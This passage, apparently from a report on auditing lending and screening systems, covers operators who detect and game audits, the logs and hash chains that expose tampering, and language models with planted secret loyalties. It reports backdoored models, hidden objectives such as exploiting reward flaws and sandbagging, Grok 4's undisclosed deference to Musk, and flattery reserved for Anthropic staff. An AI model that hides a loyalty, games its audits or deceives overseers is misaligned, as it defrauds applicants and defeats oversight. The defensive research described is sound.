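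Counterfactual testing is difficult at a lender. Identity checks would reject most fictitious applicants, and an exception list keyed to account numbers would not match an invented person with the right name. For the automated stages, the lender could provide a copy of the system with the current exception list and settings, along with real customers' identifiers. The human stages are harder to test, because staff could not review 26,000 test files and a loan officer who wants to help a cousin has no reason to approve a stranger with the cousin's name. Testing would also miss a threshold that someone had lowered for one afternoon and restored before the test.

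### Operators who recognise the auditor

The discussion so far assumes that the auditor receives honest answers. An operator involved in the favouritism could identify the auditor's queries and answer them according to the approved rules, while still favouring the same people in production.

Something similar may have happened with Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents found that Meta had realised Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company dealt with scam advertisements, so its staff identified the most common search terms (Carrier Management, 2025). According to Godinot and colleagues, Meta then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they returned. A Meta spokesperson said the removals were part of genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

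A swap test is easy to recognise because dozens of files arrive with identical merits. Vohra and Ravikiran asked language models what such comparisons were for, and the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time without being offered that answer. When the candidates' qualifications also varied, the figure fell to 2%. This doesn't show that the models changed their answers when they recognised a test, but a dishonest operator could write a simple filter to detect tests and change the answers. An auditor can make the test harder to detect by spreading the queries over several weeks and varying details that don't affect the decision.

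The operator may need to change very few answers to hide a gap in approval rates. In the earlier example of a balanced audit of 400 queries, changing two answers hides a gap that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. Godinot and colleagues proved that the operator must change at least (|d| − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up, where d is the true difference in approval rates, ε is the tolerance and n_min is the number of people from the smaller group in the audit. If the smaller group has only 40 people, changing one answer is enough to hide the same gap.

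An operator would have to change up to 600 answers to hide twelve favoured names in the swap test, because each name appears on 50 files. If it knows the names, it can make all of these changes automatically.

The auditor can compare the operator's answers with what ordinary customers receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the data a platform gives to auditors against its public interface. Earlier comparisons of this kind found discrepancies at TikTok and Meta. The method works only if the platform doesn't also recognise the auditor on the public interface. A lender's auditor could recruit real applicants, but few of them would have any connection to the culprit.

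A company can also answer honestly during the audit and then make dishonest decisions afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a company that passes with one model and then deploys another. Larger audits and tighter tolerances reduce this manipulation but don't eliminate it. The auditor may be dishonest too, as Tipton's presence at lottery audits showed. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this by using several auditors over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check each new report against earlier results.

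### Canaries and hidden queries

A canary is a query whose correct answer the auditor knows from another source, such as the lender's public website. If the operator changes the answer to a canary, the auditor detects the change. When the operator changes m of n answers, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, where k is the number of canaries and q is the chance that the operator fails to recognise one. The same formula applies to random checks of loan files.

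Few changes therefore mean a low chance of detection. The hidden-query protocol of Godinot and colleagues, which forces an operator hiding a group gap to make more changes, has three steps:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it can't change them later.
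3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a random subset without revealing which cases are in it.

The last step uses private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts a list with a 1 at the position of the answer it wants and 0 everywhere else. The operator combines the encrypted list with its table of answers, without decrypting the list, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. Each retrieval from a one-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

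Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers an operator would have to change to hide half of its original gap, and how often 50 canaries would detect those changes.

| Data and groups | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden queries | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
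| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol was designed to detect gaps between groups, and it loses its advantage when favouritism is narrow. Suppose the candidate set has 2,000 cases and the operator changes the answers for twelve favoured applicants. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 12/2,000)⁵, or about 2.4%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 623 canaries, almost a third of the set.

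The larger set even makes detection less likely. If the same twelve applicants were in an ordinary audit of 400 cases, five canaries would have an 11.4% chance of catching a change. An operator hiding a group gap has to change more answers as the set grows, but an operator hiding favouritism towards twelve applicants still has only twelve answers to change. Keeping the auditor's choice of cases secret doesn't help either, because the operator already knows which twelve those are.

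### Using what the auditor already knows

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies auditors who have their own set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor counts how often the operator's answers differ from the correct ones, and suspects manipulation if the count is higher than a good model should produce. The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because an operator who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

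Even a secret set gave limited protection in the experiments. Operators could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs, which models do well, the difference operators could hide fell to zero as the audit grew. In the other cases, they could still hide some of the gap even with up to 5,000 examples.

Twelve changed answers would be far too few for this method to detect. The honest models in the experiments disagreed with the known answers in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, or 500 to 1,000 out of 5,000. Chance alone would typically move that count by more than 20.

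Knowledge about a particular suspect is much more useful. Suppose the auditor has obtained a suspect's application and the letter approving it, and submits the same application as a test. If the operator refuses it, as the approved rules require, the refusal contradicts the letter. If the operator approves it again, the auditor can resubmit it under control identities and see whether they get the loan too. An honest system could also contradict the letter if it had changed since then, so the auditor needs production records to confirm which model and settings applied on the date of the letter.

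## Testing language models for loyalty to a named party

A credit model returns a score, so it can favour someone only by making that score too high. A language model that screens, ranks or advises returns text, which can favour someone in many ways. Suppose a lender uses one to summarise applicants' documents for the team that handles overrides, and leaves the decisions to that team. If a summary omits two missed payments and calls a struggling business "recently expanded", an honest loan officer with no connection to the applicant may approve someone who should be refused under the lender's rules.

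A language model can also recognise someone without seeing their name. A covering letter that mentions a small town, a former employer and a patent may point to one person.

### Secret loyalties

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, study this problem in general-purpose models. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests without telling operators, auditors or users. The favoured party could be a government, a company or an executive.

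They describe loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model helps the favoured party, and action breadth is how freely it chooses the way to help. A lender's model could combine them in four ways:

| | Fixed action | Action chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Recommends approval whenever an application contains a certain phrase | Writes a kinder summary, in whatever way suits the file, when one company applies for a loan |
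| **Broad activation** | Puts one company first in every list of suppliers | Looks for ways to help the company in every task |

A model that responds to a narrow trigger with a fixed action has an ordinary backdoor, and an auditor can search for the trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that such a search may fail against a broad loyalty, because no single change activates it. The model would act whenever an opportunity seemed useful and safe. The essay suggests looking for unequal treatment instead, by checking whether the model reasons differently about helping one party than about harming it, and whether it does the same for other parties.

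### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, deferred to Musk without telling its users. It consulted his stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended, and said it arose from information the model had about its own origins. Kwon and colleagues use the episode to illustrate undisclosed deference, whether planned or not.

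Nobody has shown that anyone put this deference into Grok 4 on purpose, so it does not meet the definition of a secret loyalty. An auditor who tested only the model's answers could have found the deference but not its cause. To establish intent, the auditor would need evidence of what the developers did, such as training data and internal instructions.

The episode also suggests some names to test. If a model can end up deferring to its maker's owner by accident, a company that screens job applicants or suppliers with a language model should check how the model treats its own vendor, the vendor's executives and their other businesses.

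### An audit of models with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty that had been planted in a model. They prepared versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all loyal to the same politician, whom the paper does not name. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

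The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme intent and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

The auditors could query the models but not examine their weights. They used five static techniques, meaning ones with prompts written in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of its answer for it
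- writing the first words of what looked like its private notes
- having it continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with five levels of prior knowledge, collecting 30 answers for each technique, model and level. The last column gives the highest detection rate any technique achieved on any of the three models.

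| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | When this loyalty activates, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| 4 | Whom it favours, but not when it activates | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

The first three levels produced no detections in 3,150 answers, including those from four further variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. Knowing when the loyalty activated did not help an auditor who did not know whom it favoured. At level 4, direct questions worked best, but the detection rate across all five techniques was only 3% to 6% of answers, depending on the model's size.

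These rates are per answer, which makes the techniques look weaker than they would be in a full audit. At 17%, an auditor who asked 30 direct questions would get about five revealing answers, and one might be enough to start an investigation. But the auditor would have to tell real loyalties from invented ones, because language models often make up hidden objectives when questioned suggestively. Lamerton and Roger could check each alleged loyalty against the one they had planted, and they found that their automated judge was wrong about 35 of the 106 answers it flagged. A real auditor who knows only the politician's name could not make that check.

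Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model holds whole conversations with the suspect model and another scores them. At levels 1 to 4, the tampered models' scores were largely indistinguishable from those of clean ones. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger read the conversations and found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with tampered models, depending on the model's size. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest clean model, compared with 40% for its tampered version. With only 20 conversations per model, these rates are imprecise, but an auditor who looked at these two models alone might well have concluded that the clean one had been tampered with.

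### Swapping in other politicians

A clean model that goes along with anyone's extreme request is unsafe, but it isn't loyal to a particular politician. To distinguish general compliance from loyalty, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the favoured one. This applies the counterfactual test from the previous section to conversations instead of loan files.

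Both the static techniques and Petri distinguished the favoured politician from the others, though not by a wide margin. The static techniques flagged 18% of 50 answers about the favoured politician, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. Petri's scores for the favoured politician stood out on three of four measures. When the auditor knew the politician but not what activated the loyalty, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between politicians, because the behaviour hardly ever appeared.

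The choice of control names also affects the result of a swap test. In one less selective variant of the model, the loyalty extended to politicians who resembled the favoured one. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one such politician and in none of 11 about a less similar figure. An auditor who compared the favoured politician only with close allies would have seen a much smaller gap. A swap test on a language model therefore needs some controls who closely resemble the person suspected of being favoured, to rule out ordinary bias, and some who do not, in case the favouritism extends to similar people.

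### Screening the training data

An auditor with the training data can search it for signs of the loyalty before the model is trained. Lamerton and Roger gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They did not tell it which politician to look for. They repeated this with three datasets containing progressively smaller shares of poisoned conversations.

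| Share of poisoned conversations | Rated 5 out of 5 | Actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The screening model also gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, about 2% of the harmless ones. The samples should have contained about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations, so the model caught roughly a third to a half of them. Its top ratings became less reliable mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find.

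This problem is worse in a large dataset. Suppose 1,000 of a million training conversations are poisoned, and the screen catches 40% of them while flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 150 flagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, compared with about 3,000 conversations without the screen. These estimates are rough because the screen's rates are based on so few conversations.

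Lamerton and Roger consider data screening a primary line of defence, and they argue that a single flagged sample is enough to trigger an investigation. This works only if the reviewer recognises the sample as poison. Their poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which is alarming regardless of who benefits. A training example in which a model writes a generous summary of one company's loan application would look ordinary, and the reviewer would have to compare it with examples about other companies to notice the favouritism.

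Someone might also poison the data without mentioning the favoured party. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes Phantom Transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which training text made models fond of the United Kingdom even after the researchers had removed every overt reference to the country. Even a screening model that had been told exactly how the attack worked could not prevent it. The essay points out that fondness for a country is far from a strategy for advancing its interests. Targeted favouritism does not need a strategy, though, because a slight fondness for one supplier could be enough to decide a close tender.

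### Audits with more access

Other researchers have held auditing games, in which one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and three of four teams discovered the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. These tools break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, so they require access to the model's internals.

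Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once, so researchers have begun to use AI investigators. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI investigator tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. It solved the same game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

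Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
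| Summaries of Petri's conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Many raw text continuations | Queries without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | Queries without the chat format | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the investigator supplied | Queries with control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Model internals | 22.3% |

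The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals, but they required more control over its input than a normal chat window allows, so an auditor would have to ask the vendor for that control. They also required a second language model to generate many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chatting with the model.

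Tools that examined the model's internals helped the investigator audit some models and made it worse at auditing others. The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the strongest training against admitting it. For that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use helpful evidence. For example, one model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator interpreted it as flattery.

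One of the 14 behaviours was close to targeted favouritism. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company where several of the study's authors work, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat, and no tool that examined the models' internals helped. Having the models write messages as if they were the user did help. They invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the models treated people from different AI companies. This exposed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. An auditor of a screening model could similarly have it write many job applications or loan requests, check whether one employer or company comes up unusually often, and then run a swap test on that name.

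An auditor with the model's weights can also attach a small add-on that makes the model describe behaviour it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such an add-on on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to unfamiliar ones. On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The real advantage may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for raw text continuations after correcting an error in some of their models and rerunning the experiments.

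The descriptions can be incomplete. When Shenoy and colleagues tested models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher, the add-on's descriptions often revealed that the models would obey harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. An auditor might similarly learn that a model favours someone without learning what activates the favouritism. The add-on also works less well if the behaviour was already in the model on which developers trained the add-on. For two behaviours, including favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, the share of answers that revealed the behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. The add-on is therefore likely to be less useful to an auditor who suspects the vendor of the original model.

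False alarms are another limitation. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperformed and that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the add-on, 33.0% of the models' answers mentioned underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. An earlier version of the technique also worked poorly on models whose developers had used different training settings. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reduced this problem by including blends of existing models in the add-on's training data, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

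A probe is a simpler way to use a model's internals. It is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and estimates, for example, whether the model is lying. Lamerton and Roger think such methods might succeed where their own audit failed, but they did not test any. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. Probes have matched or beaten query-only monitoring at several tasks, including detecting some kinds of lying, but one study found them ineffective on models with a hidden goal.

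None of the AuditBench success rates measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in the benchmark has one. An audit can also count as successful with nine wrong guesses. A lender that received ten suspicions about its model would still need to run a swap test on each one.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

Despite these seemingly discouraging results, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders have several structural advantages. Every loyalty benefits someone, so auditors can list the possible beneficiaries. For the most advanced models, the essay estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list covers every insider with access to the training systems. If a company catches the culprit, it can dismiss or prosecute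 them and retrain the model with more confidence. A culprit who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors', so auditors can use the models to check each other's work.

The essay also suggests that defenders could plant loyalties in test models and study the traces they leave. Introspection adapters already work in much the same way. Kwon and colleagues likewise think that a loyalty's focus on a specific party gives defenders something to search for.

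The essay's main claim is that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that emerge unintentionally in training. It also expresses doubt that AI companies have the necessary monitoring in place.

Lamerton and Roger's results support one part of the argument, since detection rose above zero only when the auditor had the right name. But even a short list of names can require a long search, because an auditor who doesn't know when the loyalty activates has to test each name in many situations. Testing 25 names in 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 20,000 conversations. With 2,000 names it takes 1.6 million, and a person or a program has to judge each one. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

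Comparing different companies' models has a weakness too. Untampered models often disagree about individual applicants, so a disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. The auditor would learn more by running the same swap test on each model and looking for a name that gains an advantage in only one of them. Even this comparison fails if all the vendors built on the same corrupted open model.

On the current evidence, the model's developer has most of the advantages in detecting such loyalty. It can control who handles the training data, keep a clean version for comparison and examine the weights. An outside auditor who can only query the model, and does not suspect it of favouring any particular party, faces the same conditions under which Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing.

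### From test models to screening systems

A screening system is in one respect easier to audit than a chatbot, because the auditor knows when a favour would occur. A model that favours a company in lending has to do so when the company applies for a loan. An auditor who submits a suspect's application is therefore working in conditions close to level 5 of Lamerton and Roger's audit, where the swap test worked. Each test also takes less work, since it needs one application instead of a long conversation.

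Listing the parties a model might favour is harder. The beneficiary of a corrupt loan model could be a little-known private individual as easily as a head of state or a chief executive. Lists of staff, vendors and their relatives help, but they will miss some people.

The favour may also be much less conspicuous than encouragement of political violence. If the model writes summaries, the auditor needs a way to measure how favourable they are, such as counting the unfavourable facts they omit. Suppose the auditor prepares 50 files with ten unfavourable facts each. The summaries include 90% of these facts under the control names and 84% under a suspect's name. With 500 facts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points is unlikely to be chance if the omissions are independent. A person reading one summary at a time would hardly notice that the average number of omitted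 facts had risen from one to 1.6.

As with any swap test, the auditor has to change every clue to the person's identity and make the tests look like ordinary work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Their measure of how closely its tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A lender could supply the instructions it gives its model and copies of real files, which should make the tests more realistic than any an outsider could invent.

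The success rates may not hold in other settings. The test models were fairly small, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted through narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more diffusely. However, their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, and a stronger one would probably use the same tools better.

Many lenders and employers rent a language model from a vendor and can only send it queries. They can run swap tests, but they can't examine the training data or attach an introspection adapter. The vendor can do both, but its check is of little use if its own staff planted the loyalty. A check by an independent auditor with access to the weights would be more convincing, as long as the vendor keeps running the model the auditor examined.

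## Provenance logs and replaying decisions

A clean test result is relevant to a decision only if the operator used the tested model to make that decision. An auditor can establish this from a provenance log, a tamper-evident record of which data, code, model version and people produced each decision. With a good log, the auditor can also replay past decisions by running the approved model on the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded decisions.

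### What to record

The lender's log might contain this entry for a favoured applicant whom a manager approved by hand:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received, with source and time | Income of $41,000 from a payslip, two missed payments from the credit bureau, 9:02 a.m. | Whether the inputs match the original documents |
| Model version | Hash (fingerprint) of the model file | Whether the lender used the approved model |
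| Settings version | Threshold 600, exception list 118 | Whether someone changed the settings without approval |
| Score and automatic decision | 560, refuse | Whether the approved model gives the same score |
| Override | Approved by a named manager at 2:15 p.m., "additional documents reviewed" | Who intervened, and for whom |
| Final outcome | $10,000 paid at 4:40 p.m. | Whether the payment matches the decision |

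The log should record the raw input values, before the lender's software fills gaps or combines fields. Otherwise, tampering in that software would leave no trace.

Important events that don't belong to any application need their own log entries, such as lowering the threshold, adding a name to the exception list or installing a new model. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, also recommends identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that an auditor can reconstruct how developers produced the model.

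Storing a million full applications creates a privacy risk. The lender can keep the applications in a separate database and put only their hashes in the log. It can then delete an old application without damaging the log, but nobody can replay the decision on that application afterwards.

### Hash chains

Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logging as part of securing AI infrastructure. It is hard to stop an administrator with full access from altering a file, but a hash chain can make the alteration visible.

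A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. Ordinary checksums guard against accidental errors, but someone can construct a file to match one, as Tipton reportedly did.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

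| Record | Decision | Previous hash | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 640, approved | 0000 | a91c |
| 2 | Score 560, refused | a91c | 3f07 |
| 3 | Score 655, approved | 3f07 | d2e8 |

Suppose someone later changes record 2 to "approved". Its hash becomes 77b4, which doesn't match the 3f07 stored in record 3. To hide the mismatch, they could update record 3 as well, which changes its hash from d2e8 to 5c19. The altered chain is then consistent, and only someone who had kept a copy of d2e8 could tell that it had changed.

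This is why the lender has to store the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control, for example by sending it to a regulator every evening along with the number of records. Any later change to the records up to that point can then be detected, and the regulator can't learn anything about the applicants from the hash. A culprit could still rewrite that day's records before the evening, so a lender worried about this could send a hash every few minutes.

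Hashes held only by the operator give much weaker protection. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 bundle*, the documentation for a software tool, describes packages of logs with a hash for each package. The operator maintains the index of packages, and that index is the only evidence that no package is missing. An operator could leave a package out of the index without being detected unless someone else held a copy.

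### Signed models and build records

An operator can guard against a swapped model by having the developer sign the approved one. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The operator's servers check the files against the signed list before loading the model, and stop if even one weight has changed.

Such a check could have caught the altered file on Wisconsin's lottery machines, but only if someone other than Tipton had held the key and controlled the checking program. His job might well have given him access to both.

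A signature shows who vouched for a file, but not how it was made. Software companies record this in build attestations, which are signed statements of the source code and build system used to make a program. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades them. At level 1 a record exists, and at level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At level 3 the service also keeps the signing key away from the developers whose code it builds, so they can't forge the record. For a model, the equivalent record would describe the training run, including the dataset version, code, settings and random seed.

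Tools for signing models are fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library in April 2025. Developers can use it with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that links each signature to an account and enters it in a public log. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue the same year. Build records are less developed for models than for ordinary software, partly because a training run depends on a large dataset as well as code. In 2026, signing models and keeping build records are both still mostly voluntary.

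A genuine build record can also describe a corrupt build. Chou and colleagues raise a similar objection to proofs of training, which certify only that a training run could have produced the model. The developer supplies the dataset, the model and the details of the run, and can engineer the data to get the result it wants.

### Replaying a year of decisions

To replay the lender's decisions, the auditor needs a copy of the approved model that the lender can't alter, perhaps from a regulator's archive. The procedure has four steps:

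1. The auditor recomputes the hash chain and compares the result with the hashes lodged outside the lender.
2. The auditor rebuilds the approved system for each date, with the right model, software libraries, threshold and rules.
3. The auditor reruns every logged input and compares the results with the logged scores and final outcomes.
4. The auditor sorts the mismatches by cause.

In the second step, the settings must come from the approval records, not the decision log. If someone lowered the threshold to 550 for an afternoon, the log may accurately show 550. A replay at 550 would then reproduce every improper approval without revealing a problem.

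Running the inputs again with the logged model and settings is still a useful separate check. If that replay doesn't reproduce the logged result, the log doesn't describe what happened. If it does, but the replay with approved settings gives a different result, the lender used a model or settings that nobody had approved.

Suppose someone swapped in an altered model whenever one of the twelve favoured parties applied. The replay might produce these mismatches:

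| Cause | Decisions | How the auditor recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised override | 8,000 | The log names a person with the authority to intervene, and a reason |
| Version error | 600 | The results match an older approved model that one server was still running |
| Numerical noise | 4 | The score is within 0.001 points of the threshold |
| Unexplained change | 12 | No approved version or authorised override accounts for the result |

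Numerical noise occurs because computers round numbers as they calculate. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different hardware may add a model's numbers in a different order, so a score of 600 can become 599.9999999. This affects the decision only for applicants almost exactly at the threshold. If there are about 2,000 applicants per point near the threshold, a tolerance of 0.001 points either way covers about four of them.

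The auditor should look closely at version errors before dismissing them. If a server missed an update and kept running the old model, the error affects whoever happened to apply that day. If the old model was restored for a single application and then replaced again, someone may have chosen it for that application.

Replay avoids the sampling problem because a computer can recheck all 1,000,000 decisions. At a thousandth of a second each, this takes about 17 minutes. An auditor checking files at random would have to review 221,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one of the twelve, which would take roughly 110,000 hours at half an hour per file. A full replay finds all twelve and leaves the auditor only a short list to investigate.

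The gain is smaller if a manager approved the twelve through overrides. They would then be among about 8,000 overrides that look authorised, and the auditor would have to read about 1,770 of them for a 95% chance of opening at least one improper file. The replay narrows the search, but a person still has to judge whether the reason for each override is genuine.

### Language models that answer differently each time

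Replay is harder for language models, which may give different answers to the same prompt. They generate text one token (word fragment) at a time, usually by picking at random from likely candidates. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token. The answers can still vary because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the text.

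Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in 2025. They gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote parts of the computation so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, have since added similar modes.

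An auditor can also check a logged answer without reproducing it. The auditor gives the approved model the original prompt and the logged text up to a certain point, then checks the probability the model assigns to the next logged token. The auditor repeats this for every token, always using the logged text so that an early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

Suppose a logged summary, written at temperature zero, describes a business as "expanding". If the approved model gives that word a probability of 41.2% and its top choice 41.3%, rounding can explain why the top choice wasn't used. If the probability is 0.01%, the text probably came from another model, another prompt or a person. At higher temperatures, unlikely words can turn up by chance, so the log should include the random seed, which lets the auditor repeat the random picks. It should also include the entire prompt,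 because a hidden instruction to be generous to one company could otherwise go unnoticed.

If the model recommends approval or refusal, the auditor can run it again on the same file. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 changes between honest runs. Replaying a million files then produces about 1,000 innocent mismatches along with the twelve favours. The auditor can run each mismatched file another 20 times, or about 20,000 runs in total. Most of the borderline files will get a mixture of answers, while a file that the approved model clearly refuses should be refused nearly every time.

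All of these checks require access to the model version that produced the answer. A lender that rents a model would need a contract requiring the vendor to keep dated versions available for as long as the lender keeps its logs. Token-by-token checks would also require the vendor to reveal the model's token probabilities.

### What replay misses

Replay treats the logged inputs as true. If a loan officer overstated a cousin's income before the application was logged, the approved model would grant the loan again.

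Replay also relies on the approved model being free of tampering. If a developer edited the model or planted a backdoor before the reviewers approved it, the replay will reproduce the model's improper approvals exactly.

Finally, replay can't examine a decision that nobody logged. The auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with records kept by someone else. If the lender's bank statements show payments for 600,000 loans and the log contains 599,988 approvals, the auditor should find out who received the other twelve. A skipped customs inspection produces no payment, but the port's gate records could show that a container left without an entry in the customs log.

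### Comparing the model with an independently retrained one

An auditor can look for tampering inside the approved model by training another model and comparing the two models' decisions. Rerunning the developer's own code with the same data and seed exposes weights that someone edited after training, but it also repeats anything malicious in the code. An independent team that writes its own code and draws its own random numbers keeps both malicious code and the random-number backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues out of the new model, but poisoned data can still affect it.

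However, near-equal models disagree about many individuals even when nobody has tampered with them. If the lender's model and the retrained one agreed about 91% of people, the typical figure for Singh and Castillo's models, they would disagree about 90,000 of the million applicants. In perhaps half of these cases, the lender's model would approve the applicant and the retrained one would refuse. The auditor would then have 45,000 suspicious approvals, of which at most twelve would be real favours.

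Even if all twelve were on that list, the auditor would have to check about 9,900 files for a 95% chance of finding one. That is far fewer than the 133,000 needed when sampling from all approvals, but checking them would still take one reviewer about three years.

Sorting the list by the difference between the two scores can make large favours easier to find. If untampered models rarely differ by more than 60 points, an applicant who scores 742 on the lender's model and 560 on the retrained one stands out, but a favour that raised someone's score from 590 to 605 would not. Training several independent models and keeping only the approved applicants whom all of them reject would shorten the list, though some legitimate approvals would remain.

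### The EU's logging duties

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

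The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. For a loan system, the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" without listing fields, and it doesn't mention overrides, hash chains or signatures. A log that an administrator can rewrite might therefore satisfy Article 12, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may require more.

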